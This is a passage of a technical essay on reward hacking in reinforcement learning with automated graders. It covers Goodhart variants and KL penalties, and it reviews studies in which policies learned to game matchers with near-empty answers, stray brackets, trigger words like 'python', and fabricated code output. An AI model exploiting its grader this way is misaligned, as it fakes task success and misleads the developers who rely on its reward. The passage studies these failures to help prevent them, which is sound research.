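When training rewards a model for satisfying a grader, the match rate usually rises, while accuracy may rise with it, stall or fall. Goodhart's adage covers all the bad outcomes but does not distinguish between them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which selecting for a measure can break its link to the goal, and all four can occur when a model learns to match recorded truths.

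### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A regressional effect comes from noise. An imperfect measure reflects both the goal and some error, so selecting the highest scores also favors errors that raise the score. With an answer key, these errors are lucky matches. If a policy guesses at random among four options, about a quarter of its guesses will match, and GRPO will reinforce whatever reasoning came before them. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because it occurs with any inexact measure.

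An extremal effect occurs when selection leads to unusual cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Developers might test a matcher on 500 ordinary answers, find it 98% reliable, and then train a policy until its answers look nothing like those 500. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and considers extremal effects harder to anticipate. There is some evidence that matchers' error rates change this way. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They suspect that tests on fixed sets of answers understate the errors a policy can exploit, though nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

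The match rate can rise without accuracy when training changes a feature that accompanies truth but doesn't cause it. For example, people who know an answer often state it briefly, while people who don't may ramble. Suppose a language-model matcher has learned this pattern and tends to accept short answers. Training a policy against this matcher will shorten the policy's answers without giving it the knowledge that made people's answers both short and true, so a policy that doesn't know a date will still get it wrong.

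In an adversarial effect, someone with different goals exploits the measure. The usual example is a story, which may be untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras. The equivalent here is a response that exploits a matcher's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi mention language-model matchers that can be made to approve a response consisting only of a colon. A policy can learn to write such responses without having goals of its own.

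These categories overlap. A lone colon, for example, is also very unlike the answers anyone would use to test a matcher. But the categories need different remedies. Averaging several independent grades would reduce the noise from a matcher's random errors, but it would not help with a symbol that fools the matcher every time.

### Choosing the best of 1,000 responses

Suppose a grader gives each response a score equal to its quality plus random noise. Quality and noise are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

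How much of this is quality? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula, which for means of zero is

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Here the variances are equal, so the expected quality is half the score, or about 2.3. That is still far above average, and choosing from more responses would raise it further, so this kind of noise exaggerates progress but doesn't reverse it.

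Rare, large errors can reverse this result. Suppose another grader measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 10 points to one response in 1,000, chosen at random. The table shows the results when each grader picks the response it scores highest from increasingly large samples.

| Responses sampled | Normal noise: best score | Normal noise: its quality | Rare large errors: quality of the best-scoring response |
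|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The grader with rare errors is better for samples of up to 100. In a sample of 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one response has the bonus. A response with the bonus wins even though its quality is usually ordinary. Quality recovers somewhat in much larger samples, because the winner is then the best of several responses with the bonus. A developer who checked 100 responses would have a 90% chance of finding no errors and would probably choose this grader.

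*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the same contrast in a more general model. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, and among the top scores, higher scores go with lower quality.

### When a reward cannot be hacked

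*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions, such as a measure and the goal it stands for, as hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising one reward can never lower the other. The paper's main theorem covers any set of policies that includes all small variations on at least one of them, as the set of all possible policies does. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

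The match rate is the average of the grader's rewards, weighted by how often the policy gives each response, and accuracy is the same average of the true rewards. If the grader gives 1 or 0 without random errors, the two averages can rank every policy alike only if it accepts all the right responses and no wrong ones. A single false positive is enough to make the rankings differ. Suppose the grader accepts every right response and one wrong response. A policy that is right 60% of the time and never gives that wrong response has a match rate of 60%. Another policy that is right 50% of the time and gives that wrong response 20% of the time has a match rate of 70%, even though it is less accurate.

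Random errors are an exception. As explained earlier, they make the expected reward FPR + J × true reward. If J is positive and the same for every question, the expected reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. By this definition, a matcher that misjudges a quarter of all responses at random is unhackable, while one that is wrong only about a single phrase is hackable. This agrees with Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

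The theorem still applies if we consider only policies with a high match rate, or only those that almost always give the same response, but it doesn't apply to a finite list of policies. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The researchers proved that a finite list always allows some imperfect but unhackable reward. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that the proof needs one more condition, which excludes only an unusual case.) So an imperfect grader might safely choose among ten saved versions of a model, although the proof doesn't show which imperfect graders would.

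A hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition counts every possible reversal, including ones that training would never reach, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as a case where optimising a measure correlated with the goal leaves the policy worse than the starting model. This is closer to what developers worry about, but it misses some failures. A model whose accuracy rose from 50% to 70% and then fell to 55% would not count, even though the later training made it less accurate.

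Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when a 0-or-1 reward goes wrong during training. They assume that the grader accepts every right response, so

accuracy = match rate × (1 − share of accepted responses that are wrong)

If the match rate is 50% and a tenth of accepted responses are wrong, accuracy is 45%. If the match rate then rises to 60%, accuracy falls only if more than 25% of accepted responses are now wrong. Accuracy can therefore improve for some time even as a growing share of accepted responses are wrong.

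In this analysis, the wrong share grows through two mechanisms. First, false positives contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a larger share moves the policy further towards them. Second, a change that favours right responses over rejected ones may favour false positives even more. Learning to end with a confident final line might do this. But such a change can also favour right responses over false positives, and if this effect is strong enough, the wrong share shrinks. The analysis leaves out sampling noise and describes only the direction of change at each moment, so it doesn't imply that a growing share will keep growing.

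### The rise and fall in earlier experiments

The best-known measurements of this problem come from the reward models that developers used before RLVR. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

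The gold score rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept going up. Gao and colleagues fitted curves using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best of n responses: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it held when they checked it on samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks. The larger of two policies gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance.

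Regressional effects with normal noise can't by themselves make the gold score fall, for the reason given above. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They didn't expect adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

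Later work confirmed that a rise and fall in the true reward is common but not universal. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, using measures that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on the environments they chose, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

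The smooth curves may also not apply to fixed rules. A reward model learns from examples, and its reliability probably declines gradually as responses become less like those examples. A fixed rule has no training examples, and it can keep accepting the same kind of wrong response indefinitely. I expect the decline in accuracy to depend more on when a policy first finds such a response than on how far the policy has drifted.

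### What it costs to drift

The usual brake is the KL penalty. Training then maximises

reward − β × KL divergence

where β is again the weight of the penalty. The hope is that the grader works well on responses like the starting model's, so a policy that stays close to it should be safe.

However, a large change in behavior can require little divergence from the starting model. If the starting model does something with probability q, making it do so every time requires a divergence of ln(1/q) nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). For a behavior that starts at 1 in 1,000, this is 6.9 nats. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses produces nearly as much divergence, 5.9 nats by Gao and colleagues' formula. Raising the behavior's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 requires only 0.37 nats.

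*DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04, so a divergence of 6.9 nats lowers the reward by 0.28. *DeepSeek-R1* sets β to 0.001, so the same divergence lowers it by 0.007. If the behavior is a false positive that the grader always accepts, switching to it completely increases the reward after the penalty whenever the policy's match rate on those questions is below 72% with the heavier penalty, or 99.3% with the lighter one. Even for a behavior with a starting probability of one in a million, a complete switch produces a divergence of only 13.8 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.55 with the heavier penalty.

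The penalty gives some protection, but it helps least on hard questions. With a reward of 0 or 1, the policy that best balances reward against divergence from the starting model multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a question by the same factor. The ratio of right responses to false positives therefore stays the same as in the starting model. If that model is right 20% of the time and produces a false positive 1% of the time, only about 5% of accepted responses are wrong, however weak the penalty. On a hard question where it is right 0.1% of the time, the same false positive rate means that 91% of accepted responses are wrong. Real training also adjusts one set of weights for all questions, so a habit learned on the hard ones can spread to the rest.

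Moya and colleagues proved that no penalty or other adjustment calculated from the training record alone is guaranteed to avoid this problem. Suppose the record contains two accepted responses, one right and one wrong. If the right one were wrong and the wrong one right, every prompt, response, reward and probability in the record would be the same. An adjustment that suppressed the wrong response in the first case would therefore suppress the right one in the second. The proof doesn't cover a person who reads the responses and notices that one lists three guesses, because that person uses knowledge of what a correct answer looks like.

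Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It ended the drift sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### Extreme errors and bounded rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a case in which a KL penalty fails even though the policy hardly changes. They model the reward as true usefulness plus an error, and assume the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

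For example, suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t³. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000. If a policy raises the share of such responses to 1%, its average reward rises by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.15 nats. For errors above a million, a share of one in 100,000 is enough to raise the average reward by at least 10, and the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Nearly every response is the same as before, so average usefulness stays roughly where it started while the reward grows without limit.

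This can't happen when the reward lies between 0 and 1. To raise the average reward by 0.5, a policy has to move at least half its probability onto higher-scoring responses, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. GRPO adds a further limit, since no response in a group of eight can get an advantage above 2.65, however large its reward.

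A few of the rewards for long answers have no formal upper limit. For example, the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues adds λ log(1 + F) for F supported claims. But with λ at 0.1, an answer would need about 22,000 supported claims to gain one point from this term, so the heavy-tailed case is not a realistic worry for the graders described here.

Ordinary hacking can still do more damage than the "catastrophic" kind. In Kwa and colleagues' example of catastrophic hacking, the trained model is no more useful than the starting model, while a policy that learns to list several guesses every time ends up far worse than it started.

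More encouragingly, they also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets average usefulness grow indefinitely. The two open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. Even an adversarial search for high-scoring text found little to exploit, since using its best result in 1% of responses would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by only about 0.026.

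Kwa and colleagues explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold score by arguing that errors and usefulness are not independent. The features that produce a high error may also make a response bad. The same seems likely for graders that match recorded truths, because a policy that lists guesses earns its false positive by not committing to an answer. Independence is also hard to replace with a weaker condition. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of usefulness, but they occur only among middling responses. Selecting hard for reward then picks out middling responses with large errors, and average usefulness returns to where it began.

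### Stopping early

If accuracy rises before it falls, developers could stop training near the peak. Karwowski and colleagues explain that peak geometrically. They represent each policy as a point in a shape with flat sides, and training moves the point in the direction that raises the measured reward fastest. If the angle between the measured and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, at least at first. Eventually the point reaches a side and has to slide along it. The new direction may still raise the measured reward while lowering the true one. Similarly, once a model matches every correct entry in the answer key that is right on 92% of questions, it can gain more reward only by learning the wrong entries.

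The stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the measured and true rewards. Training stops when the measured reward gained per unit of change in the policy's behavior falls below sin θ times its highest possible value. A less trustworthy measure has a larger θ, so training stops earlier. The cutoff is 50% of the maximum when θ is 30 degrees and 17% when θ is 10 degrees.

In tests, the rule prevented a fall in the true reward every time. But because it stops training before any true reward within the allowed angle could fall, it often stops while the actual one is still rising. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. That loss might be acceptable for a medical model but not for one that drafts homework problems.

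The guarantee also fails if the angle θ is set too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with a trusted but expensive check, such as expert judgment. But for a language model, θ depends on all possible responses, so an estimate from the current policy's output could easily miss a phrase that the matcher always accepts. Measuring the policy's overall behavior precisely enough to apply the rule would also be difficult.

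### Which error a policy will find

None of these results identifies the error that a particular policy will learn to exploit. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reversal exists somewhere, and the KL calculation gives the divergence a behavior requires once someone has specified that behavior. Moya and colleagues' condition depends on how the network's weights link different responses, which is hard to know before training.

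It may be possible to predict the general type of failure. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could calculate the true reward exactly, weakened the grader in seven realistic ways, and trained policies against each version. They report that the type of failure could be predicted from an audit of the grader and a short pilot run that measured how often the reward reached its maximum. This is useful, but the audit relied on an exact check, which most real tasks lack, and a type of failure is much less specific than the phrase or format that triggers it.

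Chance also affects which exploits a model learns. If a model wrote a phrase that exploited the grader once in every 5 million responses, about a third of training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would never produce it, and so could not reinforce it. Two runs with the same grader and settings could therefore learn different habits.

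## How training finds and spreads an error in the grader

After a policy triggers an error in the grader by chance, the trigger may spread to almost every response, or it may never become common. Experiments in which researchers planted the errors themselves show this difference most clearly.

### Four outcomes from planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute every answer, so the researchers always knew the policy's true accuracy, even when the grader was wrong. They started with an error-free grader and added errors, usually one kind at a time. The main runs used two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and lasted 500 steps, with 256 responses per step and no repeated questions.

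The results fall into four outcomes. In an ideal run, the checker makes almost no errors, and accuracy rises from roughly 20% to about 90%. In a delayed run, accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends up fairly close to it. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stalls well short of the ideal. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen: right on first attempt | OLMo: right on first attempt | Outcome |
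|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

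Accepting half of all wrong answers at random cost Qwen only 3.4 points, while accepting any response that contained "python" cost it 85.

False negatives did little lasting harm, even in an extreme test where the checker rejected every response written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that misled the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic. A model could not get around a checker that rejected every answer in some subject.

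### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

Either word guaranteed a reward, so the policy could have added it to an otherwise normal answer. With "Certainly", it more or less did this, opening with the word and then working through the sum, mostly correctly. But once every response earned a reward of 1, all the advantages were zero, so learning stopped and accuracy stayed where it was.

With "python", the policy switched to writing something that looked like Python code, followed by its supposed output. Nothing ran the code, so the policy made the output up. For the sum above, where the right answer is 79.637, one response gave −33.0534. The checker accepted these responses anyway, and they replaced real arithmetic. The share of questions that the Qwen model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 86.2% before this training to 4.0% after the collapse.

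Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage of the responses that contain the trigger when the perfect checker scores them. Suppose the policy is right 20% of the time, so a right answer gets an advantage of about +2.0 and a wrong one −0.5. If responses with the trigger are right 30% of the time, its conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2.0 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.25. If they are right only 15% of the time, it is about −0.13.

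They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different short phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of the runs show the range of results.

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
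| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases are part of normal worked arithmetic, so rewarding them led to a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat those instructions over and over without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, but the policy dropped the phrase and learned arithmetic nearly as well as it did with a perfect checker.

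That last result seems odd because the checker accepted every response containing "let me verify", so none of them could get a negative advantage. A likely explanation is that the policy learned arithmetic before the trigger could spread. Correct answers also earn the full reward, so as the policy improves, fewer responses are rejected and using the trigger gives less of an advantage. A rare trigger may spread too slowly to take hold before that happens. The two phrases differ in other ways too, but if frequency explains the result, a roughly twofold difference in frequency determined whether training produced a good model or a useless one.

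A further experiment fits this account. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error at all. Once a policy gets more than half of its sums right, doing the arithmetic earns more reward than using a trigger that is accepted half the time.

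### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

The number of wrong answers a checker accepts before training may not predict how much damage it will do. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low, and changed it to accept errors in only one direction. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

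Suppose the right answer is 100. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that aims for the middle of the range will aim for the right answer. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105, which is wrong. The narrower range contains fewer wrong answers, but training with it pushes the policy to overestimate.

The outcome also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during its run, so the error that ruined the base models had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which caused the base models to plateau, made this model collapse at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%. The researchers suggest that it could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them did little to make it improve.

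Some errors are hard to exploit even when the policy encounters them often. When the checker accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, the policy mostly failed to hit that range reliably, and the error only delayed learning. The policy hit the range more reliably when the range was around 300 tokens, close to the length its answers were reaching anyway.

The main results held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But they come from a single arithmetic task with simple errors that the researchers chose. A real matcher may have many unknown errors.

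### Near-empty answers that pass

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one of these unplanned errors when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the matcher to compare its responses with the reference answers. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a KL penalty. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, it wrote only the same short heading announcing a line of reasoning. Most of the other responses were similar. The matcher accepted about 90% of the responses.

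To find out how common the weakness was, they tested a range of matchers with ten near-empty responses. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. None answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the average false positive rate over five sets of questions and the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

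| Matcher | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained as a matcher) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| The 7-billion-parameter matcher from Su and colleagues | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Among the existing matchers, the one from Su and colleagues best resisted such responses. Zhao and colleagues hardened two matchers against them, and these accepted fewer than 1% on average. But training a model as a matcher did not always make it resistant. General-Verifier, which was trained this way, accepted one stock phrase on 87% of a set of competition problems.

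An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because on normal responses Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Larger models weren't reliably better at rejecting near-empty responses. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer of them than those with 32 and 72 billion.

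Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. As a partial test, they removed the question from the matcher's prompt. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the remaining acceptances must have another cause.

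Those models are now old, but newer ones can have the same weakness. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen models released that year. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single stray bracket as the answer to 85% of mathematics problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 responses they tried on at most 1.5% of problems.

### A more accurate matcher that failed in training

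Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure in a matcher they had fine-tuned to recheck answers that a rule checker had rejected. Fine-tuning the matcher, a small reasoning model, raised its recall on such answers from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-7B. After about 450 iterations the training reward surged, while the reward measured with GPT-4o as the oracle later fell steeply. The policy had started to submit single symbols and long strings of gibberish.

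No such collapse occurred with the original, less accurate version of the matcher, even though it accepted 24% of near-empty responses and 21% of gibberish in a separate test on fixed responses. The researchers suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit this weakness. A matcher that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning did better both at rejecting fake answers and during training. It accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of fake answer, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout training.

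Luck also plays a part. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty responses, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

### Predicting the first exploit

These cases suggest that a list of a matcher's weaknesses isn't enough to predict which one a policy will exploit. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine the matcher's behavior with the policy's. They define the exposure of a pattern as the number of rewards it can expect to earn per training step:

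exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the matcher accepts

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step, 2% of them are fake answers of a certain kind, and the matcher accepts 60% of those. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3 rewards per step. A pattern that the matcher accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.2% of responses has an exposure of less than 0.5. The first pattern should therefore spread sooner, even though the matcher accepts the second more often when it appears.

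To test this, the researchers needed a policy that sometimes wrote fake answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with 14 known kinds of fake. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three versions of the model. This let them vary how often the policy wrote each kind without changing how often a matcher accepted it. They measured both rates and recorded each kind's exposure before training began.

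They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in each of 36 main runs, using seven matchers. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of responses that were wrong, showed the pattern and passed the matcher rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed up for two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the pattern the matcher accepted most often in 6 of those runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often in 2.

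The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. The acceptance rate also predicted fairly well whether a pattern would be exploited at all, which is an easier question. In the 24 runs that used the four main matchers, an exploited pattern had higher exposure than an unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher acceptance rate 94% of the time.

Six further runs tested the idea harder. In each, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was either written less often or accepted less often than the other. In one run, the policy wrote the first pattern in 2.1% of responses and the matcher accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The policy wrote the second in 0.6% of responses and the matcher accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The first pattern took off at step 60. Exposure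 correctly predicted which pattern would take off in all six runs.

Exposure also roughly predicts when a pattern will take off. Patterns generally took off after being rewarded a few hundred times, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. The formula fitted to the main runs predicts takeoff at around step 90 for a pattern with an exposure of 3, and at around step 45 for one with an exposure of 6. In the six extra runs, patterns took off sooner, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but still within the range the researchers had recorded in advance.

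The same approach helps explain why the matcher from Huang and colleagues failed after fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned version accepted a single stray bracket on 63% of problems, versus 13% for the original. With the same starting policies and hard questions, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned matcher in all three runs and the original in one.

### Why it happened only on hard questions

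Lyu and colleagues trained on two sets of problems, a hard set that the untrained policy solved about 17% of the time and an easy set that it solved about 76% of the time. Exploitation developed only on the hard set. On the easy set, it did not develop even for patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4.

Early in training, the more easily fooled matchers accepted about 20% of responses to hard questions and about 65% to easy ones. Part of the reason is that GRPO therefore gave an accepted response a larger advantage on hard questions, about +2.0 compared with +0.7 on easy ones.

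The competition matters even more. Take a fake answer that the matcher accepts 60% of the time. On hard questions, where the average response passes 20% of the time, its average advantage is (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.40 = +1.0. On easy questions, where the average response passes 65% of the time, it is (0.60 − 0.65) / 0.48, or about −0.1. The fake answer does worse there than an honest attempt, so training makes it rarer. (The two sets also came from somewhat different sources, but the pattern in the acceptance rates held when the researchers looked at problems from a single source.)

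This also explains the one prediction that failed. In four extra runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, as a developer might after discovering it, and correctly predicted which pattern would replace it in three of them. In the fourth, the matcher accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for an average response, so that pattern had almost no advantage and stayed rare while a different one spread. Blocking the pattern that would otherwise have become common delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps.

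### One exploit can replace another

Exposure predicts only the first takeover, because it describes the policy before training. Four of the six runs with two planted patterns paired a common pattern with a rarer one that the matcher accepted more often. The common pattern always spread first, but the rarer one had replaced it by step 300 in three of these runs.

Suppose the matcher accepts the first pattern 60% of the time. Once nearly every response uses that pattern, the average reward is also about 0.6, so producing more of it brings no advantage. A pattern that passes 90% of the time still beats the average and can spread, as long as the policy still produces it sometimes. In the fourth run, the second pattern had disappeared from the responses, and the first one stayed. Right answers should also be able to spread, since matchers accept almost all of them, but a policy that submits a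 fake answer every time no longer produces any.

### What happened without seeding

Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in the three comparison runs where they planted no patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy showed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a matcher had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times less than that of any pattern that spread first.

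Yet the policies trained by Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found their exploits without help. Both were larger, with 7 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues' policy may also have found its exploit easily, because a heading that introduces some reasoning is a natural way to start an ordinary response, and the policy only had to stop after the heading. Huang and colleagues' policy took about 450 iterations to find its exploit, longer than any of Lyu and colleagues' runs lasted.

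A policy can also learn reward hacking before reinforcement learning starts. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, who first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two models, both Qwen, began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all.

Developers can measure exposure before a run with fairly few responses. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 from each starting policy on each set of problems, about 5% of the number in one training run. But they already knew which 14 patterns to look for. A larger policy may find a kind of fake answer that no one has listed, and no one can calculate the exposure for that kind in advance.

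## Learning the answer key versus becoming more accurate

A rising match rate alone doesn't show what the policy has learned, even when the answer key is right and the matcher accepts no wrong answers. The policy may be recalling memorized answers, using the expected format more often, or taking a shortcut that produces the recorded answer without the intended work. It may also be making better use of knowledge it already had, or it may have gained a new ability. These possibilities would lead to different results on other questions, so developers can partly tell them apart by testing.

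| What raised the match rate | What a test would show |
|---|---|
| Recall of stored answers | The gain disappears on questions newer than the model, or when the numbers in old questions change |
| The expected format | The untrained model scores about as well once it sees a few examples of the format |
| A shortcut | The score falls when something irrelevant changes, such as the names of the objects |
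| Better use of existing knowledge | The gain holds on fresh questions, and the untrained model could already answer them in some of many attempts |
| A new ability | The gain holds on fresh questions that the untrained model fails in every one of many attempts |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart without a large number of attempts. If the untrained model is right 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all of 16 attempts fail, but only an 8% chance that all of 256 do.

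Matching a wrong recorded answer is good evidence that a model is recalling the answer key. A model that works out its answers will rarely match a wrong one, except where it makes the same mistake as the question-writer. Suppose a test has 50 questions with wrong recorded answers. If one model matches 30 of them and similar models match three, the first model has almost certainly seen the key.

Rewording test problems gives less clear results. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the numbers in well-known problems were changed, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But when the same problem was told as a different story, the model stopped using its usual general method of writing Python code.

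The most common way to check whether a model has learned the answer key is to test it on newer questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning score much lower on newer tests such as the 2025 AIME. A lower score could just mean that the 2025 problems were harder, so it is more informative to compare how much training improved the score on each test.

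### Why a birth date is different from a sum

There are 8,100 multiplication problems that pair one two-digit number with another. A policy trained on 500 of them can learn a method that works for the other 7,600. Birth dates offer no such method, because you can't work out Albert Einstein's from Marie Curie's. A policy trained on the birth dates of 500 people could reach a 100% match rate on them and be no more accurate about anyone else.

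Some skills carry over between factual questions. A model can learn to read a document more carefully, to work out a fact from others it knows, or to abstain when it is unsure. Training might also help it retrieve a fact it learned from text but usually fails to recall. None of these gives the model a fact missing from both its memory and the prompt. The reward itself has to supply such a fact, which it does very slowly.

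### At most one bit per response

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the grader accepts a share p of responses, the average information per response is

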